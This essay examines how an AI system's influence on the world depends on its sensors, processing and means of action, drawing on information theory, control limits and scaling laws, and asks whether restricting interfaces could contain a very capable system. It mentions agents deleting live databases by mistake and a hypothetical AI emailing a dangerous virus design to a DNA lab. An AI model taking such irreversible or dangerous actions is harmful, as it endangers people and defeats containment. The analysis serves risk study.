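# How an AI system's influence depends on what it can sense, compute and do

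## The three capacities and what is meant by influence

An artificial intelligence (AI) system affects the world by taking in information, working out what to do, and acting. A chess program reads the opponent's move, searches for a reply and displays it. A self-driving car films the road, estimates where the other cars are and turns the wheel. Control theory, information theory, economics and research on AI risk each cover some part of this process, but none has a standard formula for how the parts combine to determine the system's overall effect on the world.

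The answer matters for catastrophic risk. If influence grows mainly with intelligence, a very intelligent system could be dangerous even with only one camera and a text screen. But if a shortage of senses or of means of action limits the influence of even a very intelligent system, people could keep it safe by limiting what they connect it to.

Each part of the chain has a capacity. *Input capacity* is how much relevant information about the world an agent can take in per unit of time. *Processing capacity* is how well and how fast the agent turns information into good choices. *Output capacity* is how many different effects the agent can bring about, and how fast, if it chooses well. *Compute* is the computing operations used to train or run a system. It is one source of processing capacity, but a better algorithm can get more out of the same operations. An agent's *interface* is its sensors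 and means of action, without the processing between them. In *Interface bound agents #3*, the blogger billjackson7 calls an interface narrow if it amounts to something like a single servo motor, and wide if it includes text, audio and a physical body.

### The loop of sensing, computing and acting

In a hypothetical warehouse run by an AI system, cameras above the aisles send pictures to a planner, a program that records where each box is and chooses the next moves. Robot arms carry out the moves. The cameras then send pictures of the changed shelves, and the cycle repeats.

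Computer scientists have long defined agents this way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions, starting with the one in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook, and find that all of them include some ability to perceive an environment and change it. A person has eyes and hands for this, and a robot has cameras and moving parts. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (2009) describes a software agent as having communication channels for both purposes.

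Today's agents are mostly language models with software tools attached, and the tools fall into the same three groups. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts 177,436 publicly available tools into perception, reasoning and action. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use. Stein estimated use from downloads, which measure what people install rather than how often agents call it.

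LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023), in *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, write the loop as a pair of linked systems, one outside the agent and one inside. In slightly simplified notation:

- *x* is the state of the world: where every box, shelf and arm is.
- *y* = *h*(*x*) is the sensor reading that this state produces.
- *m* is the agent's internal state, or memory, which it updates from the old *m* and the new *y*.
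- *u* = *π*(*m*) is the action. The rule *π* that picks it is the agent's policy.
- *x*′ = *f*(*x*, *u*) is the next state of the world, and the loop begins again from there.

Input capacity depends on *h*, processing capacity depends on the memory update and the policy, and output capacity depends on which actions *u* are available and what effects they have through *f*.

Their smallest example is a robot on a number line that can step left, step right or stay put. If its sensor gives its exact position, the policy "step towards zero" brings it from 5 to 0 in five steps and keeps it there. A worse sensor might give only the distance from zero. A reading of 5 could then mean 5 or −5, and no fixed rule for choosing a step from the reading works from both sides. A robot with a little memory can still reach zero. It steps right, compares the two readings, and turns round if the distance has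 grown. Starting from 5, it needs seven steps instead of five. Most real sensors leave this kind of ambiguity. For example, a camera picture of a closed box looks the same whatever is inside.

A thermostat also senses, computes and acts, but it computes very little. It compares the temperature with a threshold and switches the heating on or off. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the thermostat with an advanced robotic gripper, which estimates where an object is, models how its grip will move the object, and adjusts its policy after failed grasps.

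### Intelligence, capability, affordances and influence

People often confuse these four things, and intelligence is the hardest of them to define. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* describes it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Read loosely, this definition would make the warehouse planner less intelligent whenever somebody unplugs its arms, because it would then achieve fewer goals. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that machines can have sensors, actuators and processing quite unlike ours, which makes comparison difficult. They also quote a narrower definition, on which intelligence is only the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. This definition matches processing capacity and is better for finding out what intelligence contributes.

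*Capability* concerns what a system could do, which depends on which resources one assumes it has or can get. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues), a paper from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates three senses. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any hypothetical set of resources. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the resources it has. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using those resources to get more. In the paper's example, a language model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web, so addition is reachable because the model can find a calculator. In the warehouse, a planner with its arms switched off has the absolute capability to sort boxes but not the contextual one. If it can message a technician who will switch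 the arms on, sorting is reachable.

These resources are *affordances*, the opportunities for affecting the world that somebody has given the system, such as internet access or a bank account. Adding affordances increases the other two kinds of capabilities but does not change absolute capabilities. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) makes the same point with email. A system may be able to write to people and negotiate with them, but it cannot use that ability until somebody gives it a way to send and receive messages.

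*Influence* is how much an agent's choices change what happens in the world. It can change even when the agent's model does not. Suppose the warehouse has ten arms that each move 60 boxes an hour, 600 in all, and the planner's model stays the same throughout. Removing eight arms cuts the total to 120. If all ten arms remain but half the cameras are covered, the arms can still move 600 boxes an hour, but the planner has only an old record for half the shelves, and its mistakes accumulate as staff move things around. If all the arms and cameras work and the planner is also connected to the purchasing account, its choices affect suppliers in other cities.

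Kasirzadeh and Gabriel conclude that the profile of a single model can vary greatly with its environment and tools. Miehling and colleagues argue that researchers who look only at the model will underestimate what the whole system can do. Stein discusses real cases in which agents deleted live databases by mistake, and notes that they could do so because they had tools for irreversible actions.

Influence also depends on how much the affected part of the world matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the word "efficacy" for something close to influence, and they grade it by the agent's control within an environment and by how consequential that environment is. Their scale runs from 0 to 5. An agent with slight control over physical objects gets a 3, and so does an agent with moderate control that works only through human intermediaries. A system that can only observe gets 0 in every environment,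 but a planner with no arms does more than observe if staff read its screen. It acts through people, and its influence depends on whether they follow it. On one view, most power comes from this sort of authority.

The definition of influence leaves two questions open. The first is whether influence means what an agent does or what it could do. On a night when the warehouse system stands idle, it has no actual influence but plenty of potential influence. The second is whether the change must serve the agent's goals. A faulty planner that throws boxes around changes the warehouse a great deal. If that change counts in full, good processing hardly matters to influence, so anyone who wants to include processing in the formula must define influence as change toward the agent's goals.

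### Measuring information in bits

People have tried informally to measure an AI's influence by dividing the ways it can affect the world into three: through people, through human infrastructure and through physical matter. For people, one suggestion is to measure the chance that the AI can persuade somebody to do something, giving more weight to powerful people and important acts and less to slow persuasion. For infrastructure, the suggested measure is economic power, such as the value of the resources the system can command. For physical matter, the attempt left open what the equivalent of money would be. These measures do not share a unit, so nobody can add or multiply them.

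The **bit**, a unit from the information theory that Shannon set out in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* in 1948, can measure both sensing and action. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A sensor that shows whether one shelf bay is full or empty stores one bit. Ten such sensors have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combined readings, so together they store ten bits.

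**Entropy** measures the uncertainty of a random quantity *X* in bits: *H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*). If a box is equally likely to be in any of eight bays, its position has an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it is in the first bay half the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other seven, the entropy drops to about 2.4 bits.

**Mutual information** is how much knowing another quantity *Y* reduces that uncertainty on average: *I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*). Suppose the eight bays are again equally likely, and a blurry camera shows only which half of the aisle holds the box. Four bays remain, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the picture carries 3 − 2 = 1 bit about the position.

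**Channel capacity** is the highest rate at which a link can carry information reliably. It equals the largest mutual information between the link's input and output over all ways of using the link. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. Its capacity is 919 bits a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, and this uncertainty reduces the rate by 81 bits a second. If the line garbled half the symbols at random, it would carry no information, even though half would still arrive correct by chance. Suitable coding can bring the rate as close to capacity as desired, with as few errors as desired, but no coding can carry information reliably above capacity.

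Channel capacity can also describe an agent's influence on its surroundings. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) treat the loop from an agent's actions, through the world, to its own later sensor readings as a channel, and they call the capacity of this channel empowerment. It measures potential influence, and a value of zero means that the agent has no influence it can perceive. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that empowerment measures influence on the world as a whole only if the agent can sense the whole state of the world. For example, if a robot arm knocks over boxes outside its cameras' view, it changes the warehouse, but its empowerment does not include that change.

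### A simple candidate: *W* = *I* × *P* × *O*

The simplest way to combine the three capacities is to multiply them: *W* = *I* × *P* × *O*, where *W* is influence, *I* is input capacity (not the mutual information above), *P* is processing capacity and *O* is output capacity. This formula is a proposal that no known law establishes. It still needs units for each factor, an answer to whether the factors are independent, and a reason for multiplying them.

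Input and output can both be measured in bits per second, though Shannon's theory deliberately ignores meaning, so a bit about dust on the floor counts as much as a bit about a fire. Processing is harder to measure, because operations per second measure compute, not the quality of the choices. Nobody measures the product of all three, which would be in bits per second times operations per second times bits per second. Ratios avoid this problem. If each factor is 1 for the warehouse as it stands, covering half the cameras and doubling the arms gives 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1, so influence should stay the same. That prediction could be checked, but it looks doubtful, since the result must depend on how many orders need the hidden shelves. The ratios also depend on the scale. Ten bits of output means 1,024 distinguishable effects and twenty bits means just over a million, so going from ten to twenty doubles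 *O* if one counts bits and multiplies it by about a thousand if one counts effects.

The three capacities are also hard to separate. Sharkey and colleagues treat absolute capabilities and affordances as separate dimensions, and in the short run that seems right, because one can swap the arms without changing the planner. The boundary between sensing and processing is much less clear. In the exploratory post *Interface-bound agents #2*, billjackson7 began with five parts (sensors, input channel, processing, output channel and actuators), but then split processing into estimating the state of the world from the readings and choosing outputs, which left no separate processing part. Suppose the warehouse planner learns to judge a box's weight from how far the shelf sags in the picture. Billjackson7 would say that its input capacity has grown, rather than its processing capacity. It seems cleaner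 to say that the camera limits how much information is available and that better processing extracts more of it, but either rule is a convention. Acting can also improve sensing, as when an arm lifts one box and uncovers the label of another.

The usual reason for multiplying the three capacities is that a zero in any one should give zero overall. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly claims that removing any one of three pillars of agency (intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness) would be enough to prevent most kinds of loss of control. But these pillars differ from the three capacities, because they include goal-directedness and treat sensing as only one of the affordances. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale also gives zero to systems that only observe, whatever their environment, but it scores other systems by adding one to three points for control and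 up to two more for the environment. They offer the scale as a rough heuristic, so its exact arithmetic matters little.

Zero input may not mean zero influence either. LaValle and colleagues allow for agents whose actions depend only on how many steps have passed. Ten arms running through a fixed sequence with every camera off will still move boxes, provided the boxes are in the positions the sequence was written for. A defender of the product can answer that the sequence contains information its programmers gathered earlier, but then input capacity has to cover stored knowledge as well as live readings. Even if a zero in any factor does mean zero influence, the rule need not be multiplication, because taking the smallest of the three factors also gives zero whenever one factor is zero. The product also implies that doubling any one factor doubles influence, whatever the level of the other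 two. That is hard to believe of a faster planner whose ten arms are already working at full capacity.

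## Input: how much control a given amount of information allows

With every camera off, the warehouse arms can still put some boxes in order by following a fixed sequence. A theorem from control theory limits how much more order the cameras can add. Touchette and Lloyd proved it in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000) and gave a second proof, with more examples, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004).

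### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd treat control as the removal of uncertainty. An arm that always gets a box to the first of eight bays, wherever it started, brings the entropy of its position down from 3 bits to zero. Let *X* be the state of the world before the agent acts, *A* the action and *X*′ the state afterwards. Then

*H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′) ≤ *B* + *I*(*X*;*A*)

- *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*′) is the entropy that disappears between the start and the end.
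- *B* is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove. A blind policy chooses its action without any information about the starting state. It may always take the same action or toss a coin, though tossing a coin never beats the best single action. *B* is a maximum over all possible starting distributions, including ones much more favourable than the real one.
- *I*(*X*;*A*) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action. Only information that affects the action counts. If a planner films every shelf and then makes the same move regardless, this term is zero.

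The smallest example is a single bit, such as a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, with a switch that reverses it. An agent that cannot see the lamp removes no uncertainty, whether or not it presses the switch. An agent that sees the lamp has one bit of information, and it can always end with the lamp off by pressing the switch only when the lamp is on. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the reading carries 0.53 bits. The lamp then ends up off nine times in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy, so the agent has removed exactly the 0.53 bits that the theorem allows. If the lamp also had an "off" button, an agent could turn it off every time without any information.

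The 2004 proof starts with all the occasions on which the agent chooses one particular action. On those occasions the agent does what a blind agent committed to that action would do, except that the starting states are only the ones that led to this choice. Since *B* covers every starting distribution, the action removes at most *B* bits of entropy from this narrower distribution. Averaged over all the actions, the entropy that remains for somebody who knows which action the agent took is at least *H*(*X*|*A*) − *B*. Somebody who does not know the action is at least as uncertain, so *H*(*X*′) ≥ *H*(*X*|*A*) − *B*. By definition *H*(*X*|*A*) = *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*;*A*), and substituting this and rearranging gives the theorem.

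Touchette and Lloyd based their 2000 proof on physics. They treated the controlled system, the controller and the surroundings as one closed system whose total entropy stays constant, and worked out how much entropy could leave the controlled system. They compare the controller to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that brings order to a gas by watching its molecules.

The theorem does not support the product *W* = *I* × *P* × *O* at zero input. Information is added to the blind term *B* rather than multiplied by it, so an agent with no information can still remove up to *B* bits. *B* depends only on what the available actions do, so it counts as output capacity.

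### A guessing game

The theorem says that n bits of information give at most n bits of control above the blind baseline. This limit applies only to the total, so one extra bit of information can add more than one bit of control.

Suppose a computer secretly picks a five-bit string, with all 32 possibilities equally likely. The player then enters a string. If the two strings match, the computer prints 00000. Otherwise, it prints the string it picked. The player wants the printed string to be as predictable as possible, so success is measured by how far its entropy falls from the initial 5 bits.

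A blind player should enter any string except 00000, for example 11111. The computer then prints 00000 in two cases out of 32, once because it picked 00000 and once because the player guessed right. A player who sees the first digit can copy it and fill in the rest with ones, and so guesses right for two of the 32 strings instead of one. Each further digit the player sees doubles that number. After *k* digits, for *k* up to four, the computer prints 00000 in 2ᵏ + 1 cases out of 32, and the final entropy is 5 − (2ᵏ + 1)/32 × log₂(2ᵏ + 1).

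| Bits seen | Chance of printing 00000 | Final entropy (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Most the theorem allows (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 16% | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 28% | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 53% | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The first bit of information removes 0.09 bits of entropy beyond what the blind player manages, and the next four remove 0.21, 0.53, 1.28 and 2.83. The last bit removes more than the first four combined, much as the last digit of a password helps more than the earlier ones. The theorem still holds because the total stays below its limit in every row. The early bits remove much less than the limit allows, so the later ones can remove more without exceeding it.

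The limit starts at 1 rather than 0.06 because *B* allows for the most favourable starting distribution. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a blind player who entered 11111 would remove a whole bit, far more than in the actual game.

An agent can also waste information. A player who sees all five digits and enters the opposite of each one never matches, so the entropy stays at 5 bits, a worse result than if the player had seen none of them. The theorem limits how much control information makes possible, and how much of that control an agent achieves depends on how it processes the information.

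### Steering towards a goal

A planner can achieve low entropy and still fail at its task. One that sends every box to the same wrong bay leaves no uncertainty about where the boxes are. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, but say that control requires more.

An extension from August 2026 replaces entropy with distance from a goal, where the goal is a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent's loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, in bits, between this distribution and the one its policy produces, and it is zero when the two match. The result has nearly the same form as the original. An informed policy's loss can be lower than that of the best uninformed policy by at most the informed policy's mutual information with the environment, plus a correction term. The correction is unnecessary if the informed policy meets its goal perfectly.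 In that case, the policy must share at least as many bits of information with the environment as the best uninformed policy has bits of loss.

Suppose, for example, that the chance of rain is 50%. An agent succeeds if it goes out with an umbrella when it rains, or without one when it doesn't. It fails if it stays at home. Without information about the weather, it can do no better than toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, and its loss is 1 bit. An agent that always succeeds has no loss, so it must have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. The extension also proves that an agent that succeeds 99% of the time must have some information about the weather.

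The original theorem is not useful here because *B* includes policies that make the outcome predictable in ways nobody wants. Staying at home every day, for example, produces the same outcome every day, so a blind policy can remove the full bit of entropy. The agent that is right 99% of the time removes only 0.92 bits. Since that is less than the blind baseline, the original theorem is consistent with this agent having no information at all. The extension also covers goals that are themselves uncertain, such as that of a poker player whose best strategy is to mix raising, calling and folding at random.

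Both results concern information about the current state of the world, but an agent also needs to know what its actions do. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) measures how much of this knowledge an optimal policy contains. In a world with *n* states and *m* actions, there are *m*ⁿ policies that assign one fixed action to each state. Without prior knowledge of how the world responds to actions, each policy is equally likely to be the best, by symmetry. Learning which one is best therefore gives *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about how the world works. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits. A policy that is blind in Touchette and Lloyd's sense can still contain this kind of knowledge, as the fixed sequence for the warehouse arms does.

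### What computation cannot recover

An agent's action normally depends on the world only through its sensors. The **data processing inequality** limits what can pass along such a chain. If *X* is the state of the world, *Y* the sensor reading and *Z* anything an agent computes from *Y*, then

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

The reason is that *Z* adds nothing about *X* for somebody who already has *Y*. So *Y* and *Z* together carry *I*(*X*;*Y*) bits about *X*, and *Z* alone cannot carry more than the pair. For example, the blurry camera leaves four bays possible, and using a larger model or computing for longer cannot identify the right one from its picture.

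The agent computes its action from the sensor reading, so the information in the action, *I*(*X*;*A*), cannot exceed the information in the reading, *I*(*X*;*Y*). The Touchette-Lloyd theorem therefore still holds if we replace the first quantity with the second. The resulting bound applies to any agent with that sensor and those actions, however good its processing. This is the clearest formal support for the idea that poor senses can limit a very intelligent system.

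billjackson7 gives the example of an AI system that receives sound as a series of samples. By the Nyquist theorem, a system that takes *f* samples a second can reconstruct frequencies up to *f*/2. One sample a second is enough for slow Morse code. A hundred samples a second capture frequencies up to 50 Hz, which is enough for fast Morse code but not for speech, most of which lies between about 300 and 3,400 Hz. With 8,000 samples a second the system gets telephone quality and can follow a conversation. If each sample has 256 possible levels, the three sensors provide at most 8, 800 and 64,000 bits a second.

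The sampling limit is weaker than it looks because it concerns the reconstruction of an unknown sound. A listener who knows that the speaker will give either a one-word answer or a long speech needs only one bit to tell which, and can get it from a much slower sensor by noticing how long the sound lasts. This does not violate the data processing inequality, because prior knowledge reduces how much the listener still has to learn.

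### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Every sensor has some error, and in a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially. Touchette and Lloyd use a standard example, the logistic map, in which each value follows from the previous one by *x*′ = *rx*(1 − *x*). With *r* = 3.7825, a value of about 0.7355 would repeat forever, but near that point each step multiplies any error by about 1.78. An error of one millionth grows to about a tenth in 20 steps, and after that the forecast is nearly worthless. A sensor a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about 12 steps.

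Weather behaves similarly. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the local historical climate. Better instruments and more compute extend the range of useful forecasts slowly, because each extra day requires improving them by the same factor again. The starting error can't shrink to zero, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and chaos can quickly amplify it to a visible size. An agent with unlimited compute would still face this barrier, although it might be able to predict averages and other statistics of the weather.

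An agent may still be able to control a chaotic system that it cannot predict far ahead. A good pinball player cannot predict where the ball will be after ten bounces, but keeps it where the flippers can correct its path and looks again after every bounce. People deal with the weather similarly, by building roofs as well as by forecasting.

Touchette and Lloyd calculate how much information this kind of control needs. If every available action lets uncertainty grow by at least λ bits per step, the agent's sensor must provide at least λ bits per step just to keep the uncertainty constant. Near the repeating point of the logistic map, λ is about 0.83 bits. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulation, a controller that made small adjustments to *r* held the value close to that point from step 50 to step 150. As soon as they switched the controller off, the value began to jump around again.

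Chaos severely limits what an agent can do with one reading, however well it reasons. The limit is much weaker if the agent keeps receiving readings and can act on each one. The rate of input then matters more than the precision of any single measurement, and the agent loses control if the input is cut off.

### Limits for particular robots

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, calculate limits on performance itself, whereas entropy does not measure outcomes such as how often a drone will crash. They start from a dispute about whether a self-driving car with only cameras has a minimum collision rate that no software could beat. They do not settle that dispute, but they develop a method and try it on simpler robots. Their limits hold for any policy, however it is trained and however much computation it uses.

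For a task with one decision, the method needs two numbers. One is *q*, the best chance of success without any sensor. The other is the mutual information between the sensor reading and the state of the world. The best chance of success with the sensor, *p*, must then satisfy

*p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

If a blind agent succeeds half the time, a tenth of a bit of information allows at most 68% success, half a bit allows 89%, and a whole bit allows 100%. The lamp with the faulty sensor reaches these limits exactly. Here each further fraction of a bit adds less, whereas in the guessing game each bit raised the chance of success by more than the last. The shape of the curve relating input capacity to influence therefore depends on the task.

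Some tasks hardly need a sensor. In one of Majumdar and colleagues' tests, a robot starts somewhere in a row of positions with a wall at one end and lava at the other, and has to reach a goal in between. The sequence "left, right, right" gets it there from every safe starting position. This policy, which uses no sensor, earns an average of 3.425 points out of a possible 5. The calculated upper limit on the average score with a sensor that gives random readings is 3.5, so the policy is close to the best possible without useful readings.

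Other tasks depend almost entirely on the sensor. A robot that has to run under a falling ball does not know beforehand whether the ball will drift left or right, so no policy works well without a sensor. In the hardest test, a robot has to get past six randomly placed pillars by choosing one of ten paths, and its depth sensor measures the distance to the nearest object along several rays. Majumdar and colleagues calculated, with 95% confidence, that no policy using 5 rays can avoid a collision more than 79% of the time. A small neural network that they trained with 50 rays succeeded about 86% of the time, better than any possible policy with 5 rays. They found the same for sensor range, where a network with a range of 1.5 metres did better than the limit for 0.9 metres.

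These results require an accurate model of the sensor and a finite list of actions, and the calculation takes a lot of computation for long tasks because it goes through every sequence of actions. *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle* (Pacelli and Theodorou, 2026) identifies a more fundamental weakness, which is that the method estimates the sensor's information as if nobody were controlling the system. A good controller keeps the system close to its target, which leaves less variation for the sensor to measure. The older method therefore overestimates the sensor's information, and the error is largest when feedback works best.

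Pacelli and Theodorou correct this by making the two quantities agree. They measure performance as a cost, so their limit is a minimum. A low cost means that the state stays within a narrow range, which limits how much information the sensor can provide. That limit on information in turn implies a minimum cost. Exactly one assumed cost equals the minimum it implies, and no controller can achieve a lower one.

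One test used a simulated car that drives at constant speed around a figure of eight, with a sensor that gives its position but not its heading. At the lowest sensor noise, a bound from the uncontrolled system gave a negative minimum cost, which is useless because costs cannot be negative. The new minimum was about 10% of the cost that a standard controller achieved. The lowest achievable cost lies somewhere between those two figures, so the range is still wide when the sensor is good. For a simple linear system whose exact optimum is known, the new minimum reached more than half of the optimum when the sensor noise was about 20 times as large as the random disturbances, and over 80% when it was 100 times as large. The theory is most informative about agents with poor senses, which is also where it matters most whether intelligence can compensate.

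### How much better inference can extract

One objection to these limits is that designers underestimate their sensors. For example, the planner that judges weights from sagging shelves uses its cameras in a way their designers never intended. billjackson7 tells a wartime story, perhaps apocryphal, about German submarines that recorded their radio messages and transmitted them in short, fast bursts. Allied operators, who wrote messages down by ear, did not recognise the bursts as messages at first. Later they recorded the bursts and played them back slowly, which showed that their radios had been picking up the whole message from the start.

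Touchette and Lloyd show mathematically how much a sensor's information can improve control. In their example, a controller has to bring a varying quantity to zero using a noisy measurement of it. The simplest rule is to subtract the whole reading. If the noise has the same variance as the quantity, this only replaces the original variation with an equal amount of noise. Subtracting half the reading is better, because it halves the variance, which removes half a bit of entropy. The sensor provides exactly half a bit of information about the quantity, so no refinement of the rule can remove more. If the noise has four times the variance of the quantity, subtracting the whole reading adds one bit of entropy, while the best rule still removes 0.16 bits.

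Better inference can therefore turn a useless or harmful reading into a useful one, but it can't extract information the reading doesn't contain. No amount of intelligence will reveal the contents of a closed box from a picture of its outside. To learn more, the agent needs a different reading, which it could get by having an arm lift the box to feel its weight or by asking a member of staff. Both require some means of action, so an agent's output capacity partly determines how much input it can get.

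Rich sensors usually provide enough bits. An image with a million pixels and 256 levels of grey can hold 8 million bits, while specifying which of eight bays holds a box takes only 3. A system with one good camera may have far more information than its designers intended, provided that the facts it needs affect the image. Anyone who wants to limit such a system by restricting its sensors would have to know which facts those are, and the designers of the warehouse camera did not think of the sagging shelves.

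## Processing: what more computation adds when senses and actions stay the same

Suppose the warehouse keeps its cameras and its ten arms, and only the planner's software improves. The limits set by the sensors still hold, since they apply to every policy. But a real planner may perform far below those limits, and better processing can then close the gap.

### Estimating the state and choosing the action

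billjackson7 examines this with linear control theory, which covers systems that respond in proportion to whatever acts on them. The model has four equations:

- *x*(*t*+1) = *Ax*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*) gives the next state of the world. *A* describes how the world changes by itself, and *B* describes what the actuators do with the control signal *u*.
- *y*(*t*) = *Cx*(*t*) gives the sensor readings, and *C* describes the sensors.
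- *x̂*(*t*+1) = *Ax̂*(*t*) + *Bu*(*t*) + *L*[*y*(*t*) − *Cx̂*(*t*)] updates the agent's estimate of the state, *x̂*. The agent predicts the next state, then corrects the prediction by the difference between the actual reading and the one it expected. *L* sets the size of the correction.
- *u*(*t*) = −*Kx̂*(*t*) gives the action, and *K* sets how strongly the agent acts on its estimate.

For example, a cart on a rail might stand 8 metres from its target, with *A*, *B* and *C* all equal to 1. The agent's first estimate of the distance is zero, and *K* is 1, so the agent tries to cancel the whole estimated distance at each step. If *L* is 0.5, each step corrects half the error in the estimate, and the distance runs 8, 8, 4, 2, 1. If *L* is 1, each step corrects the whole error, and the distance runs 8, 8, 0 with the same sensor and motor. With a noisy sensor, the best *L* would be below 1.

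*B* and *C* describe the interface, so software can improve only *L* and *K*. billjackson7 counts a better *L* as a better input channel and a better *K* as a better output channel, so the model has no separate term for processing. In the product *W* = *I* × *P* × *O*, *P* would then be part of *I* and *O*.

This works well for linear systems. If engineers know *A*, *B* and *C*, they can calculate the best *L* and *K* directly and separately, under standard assumptions about noise and the cost function. A more intelligent agent could not improve on those values.

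Most systems are not linear, and for them *L* and *K* become complicated functions that somebody has to find. For example, a pendulum's motor may be too weak to lift it straight up. An agent that always pushes towards the top gets stuck partway, but one that swings the pendulum back and forth until it has enough speed gets it upright with the same motor and sensor. Better processing lets the agent find more of the control signals that lead to reachable states. billjackson7 suggests that a better *K* can enlarge the set of reachable states in such a system, but on the usual definition that set already includes every state that some control signal could achieve, so it depends only on the motor and the pendulum.

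billjackson7's split is a reasonable way to separate an agent's interface from the rest of it. But it puts all the difficulty of a task into finding *L* and *K*, and for some tasks that is nearly all the difficulty there is.

### Planning, invention and proof

A chess program sees the whole board and can display any legal move, so only the choice of move is hard. Loading a lorry in the warehouse can be similar. Twenty boxes can go on in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders. Even if the cameras show every box and the arms can carry out any order, a planner that tried a billion orders a second would need about 77 years to try them all. It needs a method that finds a good order without trying most of the bad ones.

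Mathematical proof needs even less of an interface. With 100 different symbols, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 5,000 characters, and any agent that can type can produce any one of them, including the proof of a conjecture if a proof of that length exists. A computer program can check a fully formal proof quickly, but finding one can take mathematicians decades.

The information-theoretic limits on sensors don't restrict work such as proving theorems. The axioms and the statement of a provable conjecture already determine the answer, so an agent with unlimited computation would have no uncertainty about it. Shannon's theory doesn't measure the computation needed to find the answer, which is the only obstacle here. Public-key cryptography depends on the same gap between having enough information to determine an answer and being able to compute it. Anybody can read the public key, which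 determines the private key, so an attacker lacks only a fast enough method to work out the private key.

AI systems have recently made great progress on problems of this kind. In 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or a closely related one. A disproof of the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions had followed by early December. Techkoll, a Swedish news site, lists that result beside *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mathematicians had long been able to read the same problem statements and write down an answer, so the difference lay in processing.

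These results are strong evidence that processing alone can produce what no person has managed to, but weaker evidence about how much influence it adds. A proof changes little outside mathematics until somebody reads and uses it, although a method for breaking a widely used cipher could change a great deal at once.

Inventions are often in between. Finding a design may take mostly thought, but the inventor usually has to build and test it, and how far computation can replace those tests varies by field. billjackson7 mentions an AI system that designs a dangerous virus and emails the design to a laboratory that makes DNA to order. Even with a very slow email link, the effect would be enormous if the design worked the first time and the laboratory agreed to make it.

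### What more training compute adds

A developer can increase processing by training a model with more compute, improving the algorithms, letting the model compute for longer on each task, or running more or faster copies of it. These methods have different effects and limits.

The effect of training compute is the best measured. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure how well it predicts by its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives each possible next word a probability, including the correct one, "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, averaged over many such predictions. A model that always gave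 the correct word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

Loss typically falls with training compute *C* according to a power law:

loss = *E* + *k*/*C*^*α*

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. If *α* is 0.15, for example, ten times the compute removes 29% of the avoidable loss, and a hundred times removes about half. Each further halving takes about a hundred times more compute again.

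Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson argue from such laws that a rich developer's lead will eventually shrink. *AI* (2026), a brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes their model. One developer multiplies its training budget by 3.6 every year, while another always spends $1,000 on each new model. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The gap in loss between their models widens at first and then narrows, because the large developer gains less and less from each budget increase.

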